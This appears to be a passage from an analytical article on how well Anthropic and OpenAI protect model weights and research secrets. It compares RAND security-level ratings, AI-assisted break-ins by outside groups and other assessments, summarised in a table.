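A foreign service could still use the business data to choose which employees to approach, since chat messages may show who works on an unreleased model and salary records may suggest who feels underpaid. If the messages contained research insights, those were lost too. An intrusion like this one is therefore more worrying for the secrecy of ideas than for the weights, and RAND's ratings of the two labs don't cover ideas.

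Published break-ins also give a skewed picture of how hard a lab is to enter, because few people write up their failures. If 50 teams test a lab and each has a 5% chance of getting in, there is about a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and the public will hear about that one. This makes the lab look weaker than it is against any single team. But if 50 hostile groups targeted the same lab, the chance that at least one got in would be just as high, so its security staff may be right to worry about that combined risk.

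Within about two months, small groups working with AI broke into both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that the Financial Times would soon report on. Cathedral got into Anthropic, and in September CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. This was the intrusion that reached the shared code repository and stopped before reading any source code. OpenAI included Cathedral's people in the security sprint it announced in November.

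In staffing and time spent, both groups look more like RAND's OC2 attackers, who are lone professionals, than the experienced teams of OC3. (Cathedral has far more money than RAND assumes for an OC2 attacker, but the cost of its test isn't public.) A lab near SL3 should withstand either group. But the security levels describe how well the weights are protected, and a lab can lose its salary records while the weights stay safe, so the break-ins don't contradict the ratings. They do support Nevo's expectation that AI would strengthen attackers with few resources.

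The break-in tests that SL3 requires would be more informative if the team tried to steal the weights. Anthropic could address its complaint about RAND's lack of access by publishing whether such a team succeeded and how long it took, without revealing the team's methods.

### Where the assessments agree, and progress since 2024

| Assessor | Access | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Public documents | Analysis of safety policies | Promises vague or hard to check |
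| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Public material and questionnaires | Grades from seven experts | General safety grades, none for theft |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Its own systems | Risk report, with redactions | Sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attacks out of scope |
| Hacktron, September 2026 | Outside researchers | Break-in using Anthropic's model | Reached OpenAI's code repository; read no source code |
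| Cathedral, October 2026 | Bug-bounty programme | Break-in using AI agents | Reached some of Anthropic's business systems; no weights |
| Reviews reported in December 2026 | None to Anthropic's internal systems, it says; unknown for OpenAI | Rating on RAND's scale | Both labs at or just below SL3 |
| Brianna Rosen, December 2026 | Not public | Study of both labs' practices | Neither fully at SL3 |

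The reviews, Rosen and Anthropic's August report all indicate that Anthropic can't reliably stop a capable state that targets it. Anthropic's admission is the strongest evidence of the three, because the company can inspect its own defences and has little reason to invent a weakness. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect, so the conclusion about OpenAI depends mainly on the reviews and Rosen.

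These sources may also be less independent than they look. Reviewers without access to Anthropic's systems probably read its risk reports, so their rating may partly repeat what the company had already admitted. However, their finding that Anthropic falls short of SL3 could not have come from a plain admission, because the company claims to protect against most criminals, and it has more reason to contest this finding than any other part of the rating.

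The labs have probably moved up the scale since 2024. RAND's study that year did not rate named companies, but it found that several urgent measures needed for SL3, such as insider threat programmes, were unfinished, so the labs must have been below that level. Anthropic has since described two-party authorisation and egress limits, and both companies have hired people to catch spies. That record fits a rating at or just below SL3, which would be an improvement of at most one level for a lab that started at SL2.

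A higher level on RAND's list doesn't guarantee that fewer thieves would succeed, because attackers have improved too. Hacktron and Cathedral had help from AI models that didn't exist when RAND matched defences to attackers. RAND also estimated in 2024 that labs could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but two and a half years later, if Rosen is right, neither company has fully reached the level those recommendations support.
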